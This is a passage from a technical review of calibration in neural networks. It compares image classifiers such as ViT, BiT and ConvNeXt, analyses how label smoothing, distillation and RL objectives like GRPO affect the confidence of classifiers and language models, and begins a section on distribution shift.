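Błasiok and colleagues conjecture that most deep networks are close to locally optimal on their training loss, because training minimizes that loss directly. But calibration on new data requires local optimality on the test loss. Earlier image classifiers, such as the ResNet-50 trained by Mukhoti and colleagues, fit small datasets almost perfectly, so their training loss was a poor guide to their test loss. Newer models train on such large datasets that the two losses are nearly equal, so a model that is locally optimal on one should be nearly so on the other.

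The argument has two steps, and the one about data is more certain. If a network trains on each example only once, its loss on the next batch, measured before the update, is an unbiased estimate of its test loss. The experiment by Carrell and colleagues with a million different images is also consistent with this step.

The other step is that training finds every simple correction that would lower the loss. Błasiok and colleagues argue that adding a correction may be a simple update for gradient descent in a deep enough network, but they call this "informal and speculative". Nakkiran and colleagues cite a 2024 theorem about exact minimization as partial support. Roughly, if small networks can represent a set of corrections, then applying those corrections to the best network in a slightly larger class would lower the loss very little. However, gradient descent is not guaranteed to find that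 network.

Nakkiran and colleagues give more weight to when developers stop training. Developers of language models watch the test loss and stop before it rises, while developers of image classifiers often continue as long as the error rate improves. Stopping time is not the whole explanation, because a network trained on little data can be miscalibrated even when its test loss is lowest. The early-stopped ResNet-50 was better calibrated than the final one, but still overconfident. When the test loss reaches a low point during training, further steps in the same direction do not reduce it, but a different change, such as adjusting a temperature, might.

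Miscalibration cannot refute the theorem, because it always implies a post-processing gap, but the conjecture could be wrong. To test it, one could train a deep network with cross-entropy on so much data that its training and test losses are nearly equal, and continue until the loss barely improves. One would then fit a smooth correction to the network's outputs on held-out data from the same distribution and measure the loss on a second held-out set. If the correction lowers the loss by clearly more than noise could explain, training has missed an easy improvement, and the conjecture is wrong for that network. Miscalibration on a different distribution, or after further training with a different objective, would not count against the conjecture. Good calibration in networks with a large gap between training and test loss would not refute it either, but it would suggest that data scale is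 not the main reason newer models are better calibrated.

If the conjecture fails a test, one could defend it by claiming that the correction was too hard to learn. Nakkiran and colleagues make this claim testable by counting a correction as easy if the model can learn it through a small adapter, a limited set of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed.

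## Calibration of newer image classifiers

Developers now train image classifiers on far more data than Guo and colleagues used in 2017, with designs and training methods that did not exist then. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues compared 180 models from 16 families, where the models in a family share a design and a training method but usually differ in size. They found that the newest classifiers were among the best calibrated and suggested that network design, or architecture, was a major reason. Later studies, however, found that some of the most accurate classifiers are clearly underconfident, and that two networks of nearly the same design can differ in calibration if their training differed.

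### The comparison of 2021

Almost all of the models finished their training on ImageNet's 1.3 million training images, often after pretraining on a larger dataset. Minderer and colleagues used 10,000 validation images to fit a temperature for each model and measured ECE on the other 40,000, with 100 equal-mass bins. Five families show the main pattern:

| Family | Design | Pretraining | ECE after temperature scaling, given its accuracy |
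|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Transformer | Large labelled datasets | Among the lowest |
| MLP-Mixer | Fully connected layers | Large labelled datasets | Among the lowest |
| BiT | ResNet | Labelled datasets of various sizes | Higher than ViT and MLP-Mixer |
| ResNeXt-WSL | ResNeXt, a variant of ResNet | Social media images with hashtags as labels | Higher than BiT |
| SimCLR | ResNet | Images without labels | Higher than BiT |

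ViT (Vision Transformer) cuts an image into patches and processes them with a design first used for text. MLP-Mixer also works on patches, but with simpler layers. Neither is built around convolutions, the small sliding filters used in ResNet and most earlier image networks.

Before temperature scaling, ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT overlapped in accuracy and ECE. All three were better calibrated than Guo and colleagues' two ImageNet networks and the 2012 convolutional network AlexNet. Most models were slightly overconfident. Temperature scaling separated the families more clearly. It left BiT about as well calibrated as the older ResNets, so BiT's apparent progress came mostly from the scale of its logits. ViT and MLP-Mixer remained better calibrated. After an adjustment for accuracy, NLL and the Brier score gave similar comparisons between the families.

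CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with text, was also well calibrated for its accuracy. It was not trained on ImageNet labels and classified the photographs using only the class names.

### Larger models and more pretraining data

Within most families, larger models had a lower error rate but a higher ECE after temperature scaling. The exception was ResNeXt-WSL, whose larger models improved on both. The increase in ECE was usually small. In one pair of ViTs, the smaller model had an error rate of 19.4% and an ECE of 0.010, while the larger model had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 0.017. With 400 predictions per bin, noise could account for all of the smaller model's ECE but not all of the larger model's, so the increase is probably real.

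Minderer and colleagues also asked whether such differences matter to a user who can decline a prediction at a fixed cost, as when a clinic refers an uncertain scan to a doctor. In most settings, the more accurate model of a pair led to a lower total cost than the better-calibrated one. But they compared the models at fixed rates of declined predictions, where the cost depends only on which predictions have the lowest confidence, not on the confidence values themselves. The result is therefore weak evidence that calibration matters less than accuracy, especially for users who need the probabilities themselves.

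To test the effect of pretraining data, they compared versions of BiT that had started on three datasets and then trained on ImageNet. The ECE values after temperature scaling were:

| Pretraining dataset | Images | 50 layers, standard width | 101 layers, triple width |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 0.0185 | 0.0272 |
| ImageNet-21k | 12.8 million | 0.0182 | 0.0311 |
| JFT-300 | 300 million | 0.0185 | 0.0236 |

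Pretraining on more data generally improved accuracy but had no consistent effect on calibration. The largest dataset has more than 200 times as many images as the smallest (the researchers call this a 300-fold increase). As the dataset grew, the smaller network's ECE hardly changed, while the larger network's ECE rose and then fell.

These versions of BiT also differed in how long they had trained, so Minderer and colleagues varied the size of the pretraining dataset and the number of training steps separately. With the number of steps fixed, dataset size had no significant effect on ECE. Longer pretraining lowered the error rate and raised ECE. For the 101-layer network, the error rate fell from 23.2% to 17.6% while ECE rose from 0.019 to 0.028.

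Noise may make up much of the small network's ECE of 0.0185 in each case, which makes the constant value less informative. With this many bins, even a perfectly calibrated network with 80% accuracy could have an expected ECE of up to about 0.016. The results also do not refute the explanation from data scale, because every version of BiT finished its training on the same ImageNet images. The gap between training and test loss in that last stage may have stayed large regardless of how much data came before.

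### Is architecture the reason?

Minderer and colleagues concluded that model size and amount of pretraining could not fully explain why ViT models were better calibrated than BiT models, because changing either in a BiT model did not make it as well calibrated as a ViT of the same accuracy. This was part of their reason for pointing to architecture, and they speculated that the absence of convolutions might help. But the two families can also differ in their optimizers, data augmentation and regularization, which this argument does not rule out as causes.

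The results in "Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" show that training also affects calibration. SimCLR and BiT are both ResNets, but BiT was better calibrated at a given accuracy. The most obvious difference between them is that BiT was pretrained with labels and SimCLR without them. A difference in calibration between a ResNet and a transformer may therefore come from training rather than architecture.

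*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance...* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) provides stronger evidence, using models from two public collections. Some ViTs had lower ECE than all other designs, even after temperature scaling. The best had an ECE of 0.0054, which is low enough to be mostly noise. Other ViTs did not have this advantage, although they were trained with similar amounts of data and strong augmentation. One of the successful training recipes used no pretraining. Galil and colleagues compared the training settings and found no clear explanation for the difference.

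They also found almost no correlation between ECE and accuracy or number of parameters across all the models. Within a single family, the correlation was often strong, but its direction varied. ECE rose with size in DLA, a convolutional family, and fell in XCiT, a transformer family. Calibration worsened mildly with size in the 2021 comparison, but this does not hold for all model families.

Studies comparing transformers with convolutional networks have often given the transformers newer training methods or more data. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) criticize earlier studies for this in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*. For a fairer comparison, they included ConvNeXt, a convolutional network whose developers borrowed many design choices and training methods from transformers. All of their main models were pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The most accurate convolutional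 network was better calibrated on ImageNet than the most accurate transformer, although neither group did better on every test.

This result makes it doubtful that transformers have an inherent advantage, but it does not isolate the effect of architecture. Pinto and colleagues kept each model's usual training recipe because an unfamiliar recipe can make a network perform much worse. They therefore compared each architecture at its best, including any benefits of its recipe.

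*ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) also reports better calibration for a ConvNeXt than for a ViT when both were trained on labelled images. The supervised models were slightly underconfident, while the CLIP models were overconfident. The paper attributes this difference to training data and objectives more than to architecture, though some of its evidence comes from artistic renderings rather than ordinary ImageNet photographs. Galil and colleagues report a more favourable result for CLIP, with their best CLIP model reaching an ECE of 1.3%, lower than 96% of the other models. That model had an added linear classifier, which worsened calibration in some other CLIP models, so knowing only that a model uses CLIP is not enough to predict how well calibrated it is.

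In 2026, Dogah still cited Minderer and colleagues as finding that ViTs are better calibrated than convolutional networks. That fairly describes the models in their study, but later comparisons do not support it as a general claim about the two architectures.

Architecture can still affect calibration. Tao and colleagues trained their convolutional networks in nearly the same way, so differences in design probably explain much of the variation in ECE. But the networks' ranking on one dataset did not carry over to others, and the researchers drew a similar conclusion from 11 vision transformers. On CIFAR-10, a network's rank before temperature scaling was also almost uncorrelated with its rank afterwards. A design that is well calibrated in one setting may therefore not be well calibrated in general.

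### Underconfident classifiers

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer classifiers, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were underconfident. BEiT and EVA are transformers that first learn from images with some patches hidden, a method called masked image modelling. The study compared the three newer classifiers with three older designs, ResNet, ViT and Swin (a transformer that processes an image in small windows), using ECE with 15 equal-mass bins on ImageNet.

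The three newer networks were more accurate, but their ECE was higher because they were underconfident. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of the images correctly and had an ECE of 0.094, so its average confidence was about 77% if it was underconfident in every bin. ViT classified 81.8% correctly and had an ECE of 0.038.

Temperature scaling reversed this order, reducing ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and ViT's to 0.021. Most of ConvNeXt's error therefore came from logits that were too small by a common factor, whereas the older networks had logits that were too large. Hekler and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy and calibration in the newer models, but for this pair it disappears after temperature scaling.

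Swin differed in that temperature scaling hardly improved its calibration, while more flexible methods such as isotonic regression helped. The model may therefore have been overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others, as in the earlier example with squeezed margins.

The two studies tested different models, so these results contradict the 2021 comparison less directly than they seem to. Minderer and colleagues had already found one strongly underconfident model family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent. They left it out of their main comparison and discussed it in an appendix, where they noted that it was the only family trained with label smoothing.

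The amount of pretraining data also probably does not explain the gap between ConvNeXt and ViT, since both were pretrained on the large version of ImageNet. The BEiT and ViT models in this study use nearly the same transformer and similar pretraining images, yet only BEiT was underconfident. This suggests that BEiT's training caused the difference, although the study does not show which part of the training was responsible. Hekler and colleagues say that they did not separate the effects of design, data and training.

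### How a training recipe can lower confidence

Minimizing cross-entropy trains a network to match its training labels. If developers change those labels, the loss is still strictly proper, but the predictions that minimize it no longer match the true distribution of the original labels.

Label smoothing shows this most clearly. Let the smoothing strength $\varepsilon$ be the share of each label that it spreads over all $K$ classes. If the true probability of class $k$ for some input is $q_k$, the forecast with the lowest expected loss becomes

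$$p_k = (1-\varepsilon)\,q_k + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

With label smoothing at a common strength of 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the confidence that minimizes the training loss on an image with only one possible label is about 0.90 instead of 1. A network that learned to predict the smoothed label probabilities perfectly would be underconfident on every image where its prediction is more likely to be correct than a random guess.

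This effect is large enough to explain ConvNeXt's ECE. Suppose that a network would be perfectly calibrated without smoothing and has an accuracy of 86.2%. With a smoothing strength of 0.1, its average confidence would be

$$0.9 \times 0.862 + 0.0001 \approx 0.776$$

and its ECE would be about 0.086, close to the 0.094 that Hekler and colleagues measured. The match does not prove that smoothing was the cause. Hekler and colleagues do not report the smoothing strength for any of their models, and other methods can lower confidence too.

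The same formula shows why a temperature can correct most of this error but not all of it. With a temperature of 0.7, the confidence on an image with only one possible label rises from 0.90 to 0.998, close to the correct value of 1. If an image instead has two possible labels with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, smoothing lowers the confidence to 0.54, and the same temperature raises it to 0.64, slightly above the correct value of 0.6.

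Minderer and colleagues tested label smoothing by training copies of EfficientNet-B4, a convolutional network, with different smoothing strengths. Smoothing lowered the networks' confidence, and before temperature scaling some smoothed networks had the lowest ECE. After temperature scaling, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every level of image corruption. ResNets behaved similarly. Because only the smoothing strength changed, these results are much better evidence of what smoothing does to calibration than a comparison of published models.

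Mixup and CutMix change both the images and the labels. CutMix pastes part of one photograph into another and mixes their labels in proportion to the areas. If an image is 70% cat and 30% dog, the network should give those two classes probabilities of about 0.7 and 0.3. But the test photographs are not mixed, and the loss on mixed images does not determine what the network should output for ordinary ones. A network that has rarely been trained on images with a single certain label may give too low a probability to the correct class on an ordinary photograph of a cat. Hekler and colleagues cite CutMix as one of the newer regularization methods, but do not report which of their models used it.

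Distillation replaces or supplements the labels with the probabilities of another network, called the teacher. Galil and colleagues found that students were often better calibrated than their teachers, sometimes much better. The students therefore did more than copy their teachers' probabilities, since that would have copied the calibration errors too. Galil and colleagues also compared pairs of models that differed in only one training method. Distillation improved ECE more than adversarial training, pretraining on ImageNet-21k, or training with weak or partial labels.

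They do not know why distillation helps. One possible reason is that a teacher's probabilities are usually less extreme than ordinary labels. If the teacher gives a class a probability of 0.8, the student's loss is lowest when it also predicts 0.8, which it can do with finite logits. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. This would explain reduced overconfidence, but not how a student can improve on an underconfident teacher.

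Distillation and label smoothing also complicate comparisons with the theory of proper losses, because they change the training labels. Good calibration in a distilled network, or underconfidence in one trained with label smoothing, is weak evidence of what cross-entropy on ordinary labels would produce. Testing the theory requires models trained on unaltered labels, or at least a record of how developers altered the labels.

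### Medical images

Hekler and colleagues also tested whether their ImageNet results carry over to medicine. They fine-tuned ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and BEiT on four datasets:

| Task | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Breast lesions in ultrasound scans | 780 | 2 |
| Pneumonia in children's chest X-rays | 5,586 | 2 |
| Skin lesions in close-up photographs | 10,015 | 7 |
| Retinal disease in optical scans | 109,309 | 4 |

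They trained each network in the same two stages. They first trained a new final layer while keeping the other layers fixed, then trained the whole network with smaller learning rates for the early layers. They chose the training settings that gave the best accuracy in cross-validation.

The two convolutional networks were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four datasets. ConvNeXt was one of the two better-calibrated networks here, although it had a high ECE on ImageNet before temperature scaling. Hekler and colleagues suggest that convolutions suit medical images because they are good at detecting local patterns, such as edges and textures, at several scales.

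This is some of the better evidence for an effect of architecture, because the fine-tuning procedure was the same and the result held for an older and a newer network of each kind. But the networks had different pretraining, and the study did not test the proposed explanation. The convolutional networks also made fewer mistakes, which by itself limits how overconfident they could be. Noise is also a serious problem on the smallest dataset. Even if all 780 ultrasound images had been available for testing, a perfectly calibrated network could have had an expected ECE of up to about 0.055 with 15 bins.

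*A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) found a similar pattern on a smaller scale in leukaemia classification. Several EfficientNets, which are convolutional, were the best calibrated after temperature scaling. A small transformer, ViT-Tiny, had an ECE of 0.091 before and after scaling because the fitted temperature was 1.00. However, ViT-Tiny also classified most normal cells as leukaemic, so its poor calibration may reflect a failure to learn the task. This result therefore adds little evidence that transformers are worse calibrated than convolutional networks.

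### Architecture, data and training recipe

The training recipe has the clearest effect on calibration. Label smoothing lowered confidence when nothing else changed, and distillation usually improved ECE in matched pairs. The differences between BiT and SimCLR, and between ViTs with different recipes, show that a network's design does not determine its calibration. The underconfidence of ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA probably also comes from their training, but this is an inference from the size of the effect and the comparison of BEiT with ViT.

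Architecture probably explains some of the differences in calibration between Tao and colleagues' networks, and perhaps some of the advantage of convolutional networks on medical images, though both effects depend on the dataset. It could also explain part of the lead that ViT and MLP-Mixer had in 2021, since no other design matched the best ViTs in Galil and colleagues' study. But those ViTs needed particular training recipes to do so well, so architecture cannot explain their whole advantage.

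The direct evidence on the amount of data covers only the pretraining of BiT, where more images improved accuracy without consistently changing ECE. More data in the final stage of training might still improve calibration, as it did in the experiment by Carrell and colleagues with a million different images.

A more conclusive experiment would compare a ConvNeXt and a ViT pretrained on the same images in the same way. Researchers would fine-tune each with and without label smoothing, and with and without Mixup, and measure ECE and NLL before and after temperature scaling. If both models became underconfident only with label smoothing or Mixup, the training recipe would be the cause. If ConvNeXt was underconfident even without them and ViT was not, ConvNeXt's architecture would explain more of its underconfidence.

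## Calibration of language models trained on next-token prediction

A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens, the words and word fragments in its vocabulary. For any stretch of text, it computes one logit per token, and the softmax turns these into probabilities for the token that comes next. Training minimizes cross-entropy against the token that actually follows. For a text $y_1, \dots, y_N$ that follows a prompt $x$, the losses add up to

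$$-\log p(y \mid x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

so the loss is strictly proper for whole texts as well as for single tokens. In this first stage, called pretraining, developers usually make only one or a few passes over a very large collection of text. The model has little chance to memorize most of it, and its training loss stays close to its loss on new text.

Developers then usually train the model further, and the later stages have different objectives:

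| Stage | Objective | Usual data | Evidence about cross-entropy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Cross-entropy on the next token | Very large, few passes | Yes, with little overfitting |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Cross-entropy on chosen answers | Much smaller, often several passes | Yes, with more room for overfitting |
| Reinforcement learning | Highest average reward | The model's own answers, with scores | No |

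A chatbot's overconfidence is therefore weak evidence about cross-entropy unless one knows which stage produced it.

### From tokens to answers

Nakkiran and colleagues cite strong evidence that base models, which have had only pretraining, are calibrated on the next token. Next-token calibration does not guarantee that these models are calibrated on whether their answers are correct.

A language model can be calibrated over all tokens and still be overconfident about facts, because calibration is an average over many kinds of token. Suppose that 90% of the tokens to which a model gives a probability of 0.8 are ordinary connecting words, which are right 82% of the time. The other 10% are the key words of factual answers, which are right 62% of the time. Overall, 80% of the tokens are right, which matches the predicted probability, but that probability is 18 percentage points too high for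 the factual words.

An answer can be phrased in many ways. A model asked for the capital of France might begin with "Paris", "It's" or "The", and the probability of any one of these is not its confidence that the answer is Paris. Pretraining also rewards predicting what people write, which can differ from what is true. If 70% of the texts that answer some question repeat a misconception, a model that is calibrated at predicting text gives the misconception a probability of 0.7.

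Researchers measure a language model's confidence in three main ways:

- **The probability of an answer option.** The prompt lists options with letters, and the confidence is the probability of the chosen letter.
- **Agreement among sampled answers.** The model answers the same question many times, and the confidence is the share of answers with the most common meaning. If 35 of 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 0.7, with a standard error of about 0.06.
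- **A stated percentage.** The model writes a number such as "80%" along with its answer. This number is itself generated text, so nothing in the pretraining loss ties it to the probabilities behind the answer.

These can disagree on the same question, so calibration by one measure does not imply calibration by another.

### Answer options, 2020 to 2023

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, studied BERT and RoBERTa, two models that learned from large text collections by filling in missing words. They fine-tuned both with cross-entropy on three tasks and compared them with two smaller networks that had no such pretraining. These are the ECE values with 10 bins, on test data like the training data:

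| Network | Parameters | Does one sentence imply the other? | Are two questions equivalent? | Which continuation is most plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 382,000 | 1.0% | 3.4% | 6.0% |
| ESIM | 4 million | 1.3% | 3.7% | 7.0% |
| BERT | 110 million | 2.5% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| RoBERTa | 110 million | 1.9% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

The pretrained models were far larger, more accurate on all three tasks and better calibrated on two. Their best temperatures were between 0.99 and 1.39, so their logits needed little correction. Label smoothing raised all their ECEs to between 6% and 10%.

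However, *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that T5 and similar pretrained models were often poorly calibrated on question answering, despite their high accuracy.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, pretrained on 850 billion tokens. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions. Calibration generally improved with model size, and it also improved when the prompt included five solved examples.

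Kadavath and colleagues found that replacing one option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. A model can be good at comparing the listed options without being able to judge each one separately. When they asked models whether their own earlier answers were true, the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated without examples in the prompt and reasonably calibrated with 20.

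"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also reports results for models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. These models looked badly miscalibrated, but dividing their logits by 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. On these tests, RLHF had mostly enlarged the logits by a common factor.

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) became the standard reference for comparing calibration before and after post-training (everything after pretraining). *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it for the finding that post-training hurts calibration even when accuracy improves. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Among answers to which GPT-4 gave an average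 probability of 0.96, 93% were correct. For GPT-3.5, only 55% were correct at a similar probability. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show what caused the improvement.

### Calibration over meanings

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem that the same answer can be phrased in many ways. Nakkiran and colleagues instead sample full answers and group them by meaning, usually with another language model. They take the most common meaning as the prediction and its share of the samples as the confidence.

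One explanation for calibration in language models extends the link between calibration and local optimality of the loss. Suppose that on questions where a model's confidence is 0.7, it is right only 60% of the time. Scaling down the probabilities of all phrasings of the top answer until they total 0.6 would lower the expected cross-entropy by about 0.023 per question. If training finds such easy improvements, the miscalibration should disappear.

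The difficulty is that a language model generates one token at a time, so it has to spread this correction over its token probabilities. To multiply the probability of every answer with the top meaning by $c$, the model must change its next-token probabilities to

$$\tilde p(z_i \mid \cdot) \;\propto\; p(z_i \mid \cdot)\,\big(1 + (c-1)\,g_i\big)$$

where $g_i$ is the probability that an answer continuing with token $z_i$ will end up with the top meaning. Suppose that a model begins with "Paris" half the time, with "It's" 30% of the time and with "Lyon" 20% of the time, and that two thirds of the answers beginning with "It's" go on to name Paris. The total for Paris is 0.7. Reducing it to 0.6 requires a $c$ of 0.64, which multiplies "Paris" by 0.64, "It's" by 0.76 and "Lyon" by 1 before rescaling. The factor for "It's" depends on how such answers usually end.

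Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect a base model to be calibrated when it can easily predict its own distribution of answers from the question alone, even if it cannot identify the correct answer. They proved that the correction is simple to compute from the values of $g_i$, but the claim that training will find it remains a conjecture.

They tested it in more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics questions, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt included five examples, and each model answered every question 50 times. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered with a word or a sentence. Unlike Kadavath and colleagues, they found that calibration did not improve with capability, perhaps because even the smallest base models were well calibrated by this measure.

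Base models lost their calibration on mathematics and became underconfident when they wrote out their reasoning first. Calibration depends on the model being able to predict its final answer before it works through the problem, which it usually cannot do. If 30 of 50 solutions reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones, the model's confidence in the most common answer is 0.6, but in such cases that answer is almost always right.

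To test the condition, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small adapters on Qwen2.5 base models to predict each model's distribution of answers from the question alone. The models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated. This is better support for the mechanism than good calibration alone, though it comes from one family of models and one set of school mathematics problems. The theory also applies only to questions that resemble the pretraining data, so the researchers would not expect it to hold on TruthfulQA.

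### Fine-tuning with cross-entropy

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the strictly proper loss but changes the data, and its effects on calibration vary. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the base and supervised fine-tuned versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO uses pairs of answers to train a model to favor the preferred answer in each pair.

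Small datasets can produce a very different result. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on science questions, its ECE was lowest early in training and then rose, while its accuracy improved only slightly. Their image classifiers followed the same pattern, and pretraining on a huge amount of text did not prevent it in the language model.

The guarantee covers only data like the fine-tuning data, so a larger fine-tuning dataset does not ensure calibration on other kinds of data. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on general instructions can worsen calibration on multiple-choice exam questions, and suggests the difference between the two kinds of data as a reason. In that study, label smoothing reduced calibration error for every combination of model and dataset, with little loss of accuracy.

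Fine-tuning can also repair calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) took Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, and trained it further on identical data with different objectives. Supervised fine-tuning led to an average ECE of 0.034, compared with 0.135 for more reinforcement learning. The training data covered the same seven tasks as the tests and included examples of self-evaluation, so the result shows that cross-entropy training can repair calibration at least on familiar tasks.

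### Why rewards for correct answers produce overconfidence

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, and training makes rewarded answers more likely.

Suppose that, as far as a model can tell, answer A is right for 60% of some group of questions and answer B for 40%. If it gives A with probability $p$, its expected reward is

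$$0.6\,p + 0.4\,(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2\,p$$

which is highest at $p = 1$. Cross-entropy would be lowest at $p = 0.6$. The best policy for the reward always answers A, so its samples agree completely while its accuracy is 60%. Expected reward is a linear function of the probabilities, and maximizing it is not equivalent to minimizing a proper loss.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument. A policy with the highest reward on a training question gives no probability to wrong answers. Because logits change continuously with the input, the model will also be nearly certain on similar new questions, including some that it gets wrong. Ma, Wen and colleagues claim that the best policy must put all its probability on a single response, but a policy that splits its probability among several correct responses earns the same reward.

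They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training. On five mathematics benchmarks, with confidence measured from token probabilities, the averages changed as follows:

| Measure | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| ECE | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| Error in overconfident bins | 0.312 | 0.362 |

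ECE improved because accuracy rose, while the measure of overconfidence got worse. The overconfidence results warrant some caution because Ma and colleagues define the measure as a part of the ECE, which means it cannot exceed the ECE, yet the value they report after training does. They may have averaged over only the overconfident bins. The starting model had already gone through post-training, so the experiment does not compare RLVR with pretraining.

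Adding a penalty for miscalibration to the reward for correct answers creates a conflict. If a model is overconfident, better calibration requires lower confidence, but training steps that make correct answers more likely usually raise confidence. Ma and colleagues therefore have the model state its confidence after its answer, and train the answer and the stated confidence with separate rewards. This reduced the ECE of the stated confidence to 0.128, compared with 0.372 after ordinary GRPO, at similar or better accuracy.

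*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) also found that GRPO leaves models overconfident, and offers another reason. The base models in that study almost always gave their final decision a high probability, whatever reasoning came before it. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that a model already produces, and these models produced hardly any with moderate confidence.

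Reinforcement learning can produce calibrated probabilities if the reward is a proper score. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, had Qwen3-4B predict whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell, and rewarded it with the log of the probability it had stated for the actual outcome. Training with PPO or RLOO gave an ECE of at most 0.04, while GRPO gave 0.29 with about the same accuracy.

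The cause was a normalization step. GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. Let $p$ be the true probability of an event and $\hat p$ the model's typical forecast. With the log reward, the average push on the forecast is

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \frac{1-p}{1-\hat p}$$

which is zero when $\hat p = p$. But the rewards in a group also vary in proportion to $1/\hat p$ when the event happens and to $1/(1-\hat p)$ when it does not. If the forecasts in the group are close together, dividing by the standard deviation cancels these factors and leaves a push proportional to $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$. This is positive whenever $p$ is above 0.5, so the forecast keeps rising. In an artificial test, GRPO did push forecasts to the highest or lowest value allowed, and removing the division restored calibration.

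*AlphaBet* (2026), which describes an agent for forecasting events, drops the division for this reason. Dropping it would not fix miscalibration in ordinary RLVR, where the reward for correct answers already favors certainty.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) counted confident errors in a sequence of models based on Llama 3.1. There were 852 after RLVR, 13.7 times as many as in the base model but only 37% more than after DPO, so most of the increase came during supervised fine-tuning and DPO, before RLVR. These counts do not measure calibration directly, since a model that is more often confident will make more confident errors even if it is calibrated.

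### Stated confidence in models of 2026

Recent measurements of leading commercial models mostly use the confidence percentages the models state, because many developers do not release token probabilities. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, including 50 that nobody could answer without having seen a particular object or event. Five models had worse Brier scores than the 0.1875 they would get by guessing and always stating 25% confidence.

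Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier score, 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so the average gap between confidence and accuracy is a better guide to the direction of the error. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, while Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from books.

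*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found a large gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence and its accuracy on research questions. In the easier of two conditions, it gave 123 answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more. Its confidence in these answers averaged 98.5%, but only 83% of them were right, a difference far too large to be chance. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in this condition and mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was harder to find.

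Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked a version of the same OpenAI model to choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. On the 87 that remained after an audit, the model gave a conjecture it settled a higher probability than one it failed to settle about 71% of the time. This measures how well the probabilities rank the conjectures, which they can do even if every one of them is too high.

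None of these results tests whether cross-entropy leads to calibration, because all of the models had been post-trained and the measured percentages were written by the models as text. A direct test would need token probabilities or repeated samples from the same models before post-training.

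## Calibration under distribution shift

Cross-entropy rewards correct probabilities only on the kind of data a network trains on. The data often change once the network is in use, as when a hospital buys a new scanner or a website attracts different visitors. A well-calibrated network can become badly miscalibrated after such a distribution shift, either because familiar inputs occur in new proportions or because the inputs carry less information about their labels.

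### New proportions of familiar inputs

Suppose that a classifier forecasts an event with a probability of 0.8 for two groups of inputs. The event happens for 90% of group A and 70% of group B. If the groups are equally common, it happens 80% of the time overall, and the classifier is calibrated. If group B grows to 90% of the inputs, the rate falls to

$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.72$$

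and the forecast is 8 points too high. If group A grows to 90% instead, the rate rises to 0.88 and the forecast is 8 points too low.

This is covariate shift, in which the distribution of the inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. As in the earlier ten-example case, a classifier that predicted each group's true rate would stay calibrated under any mix. The possible miscalibration therefore depends on refinement, because the more the true rates vary among inputs that receive the same output, the further a new mix can move their average. In this example, the forecast can be wrong by at most 10 points.

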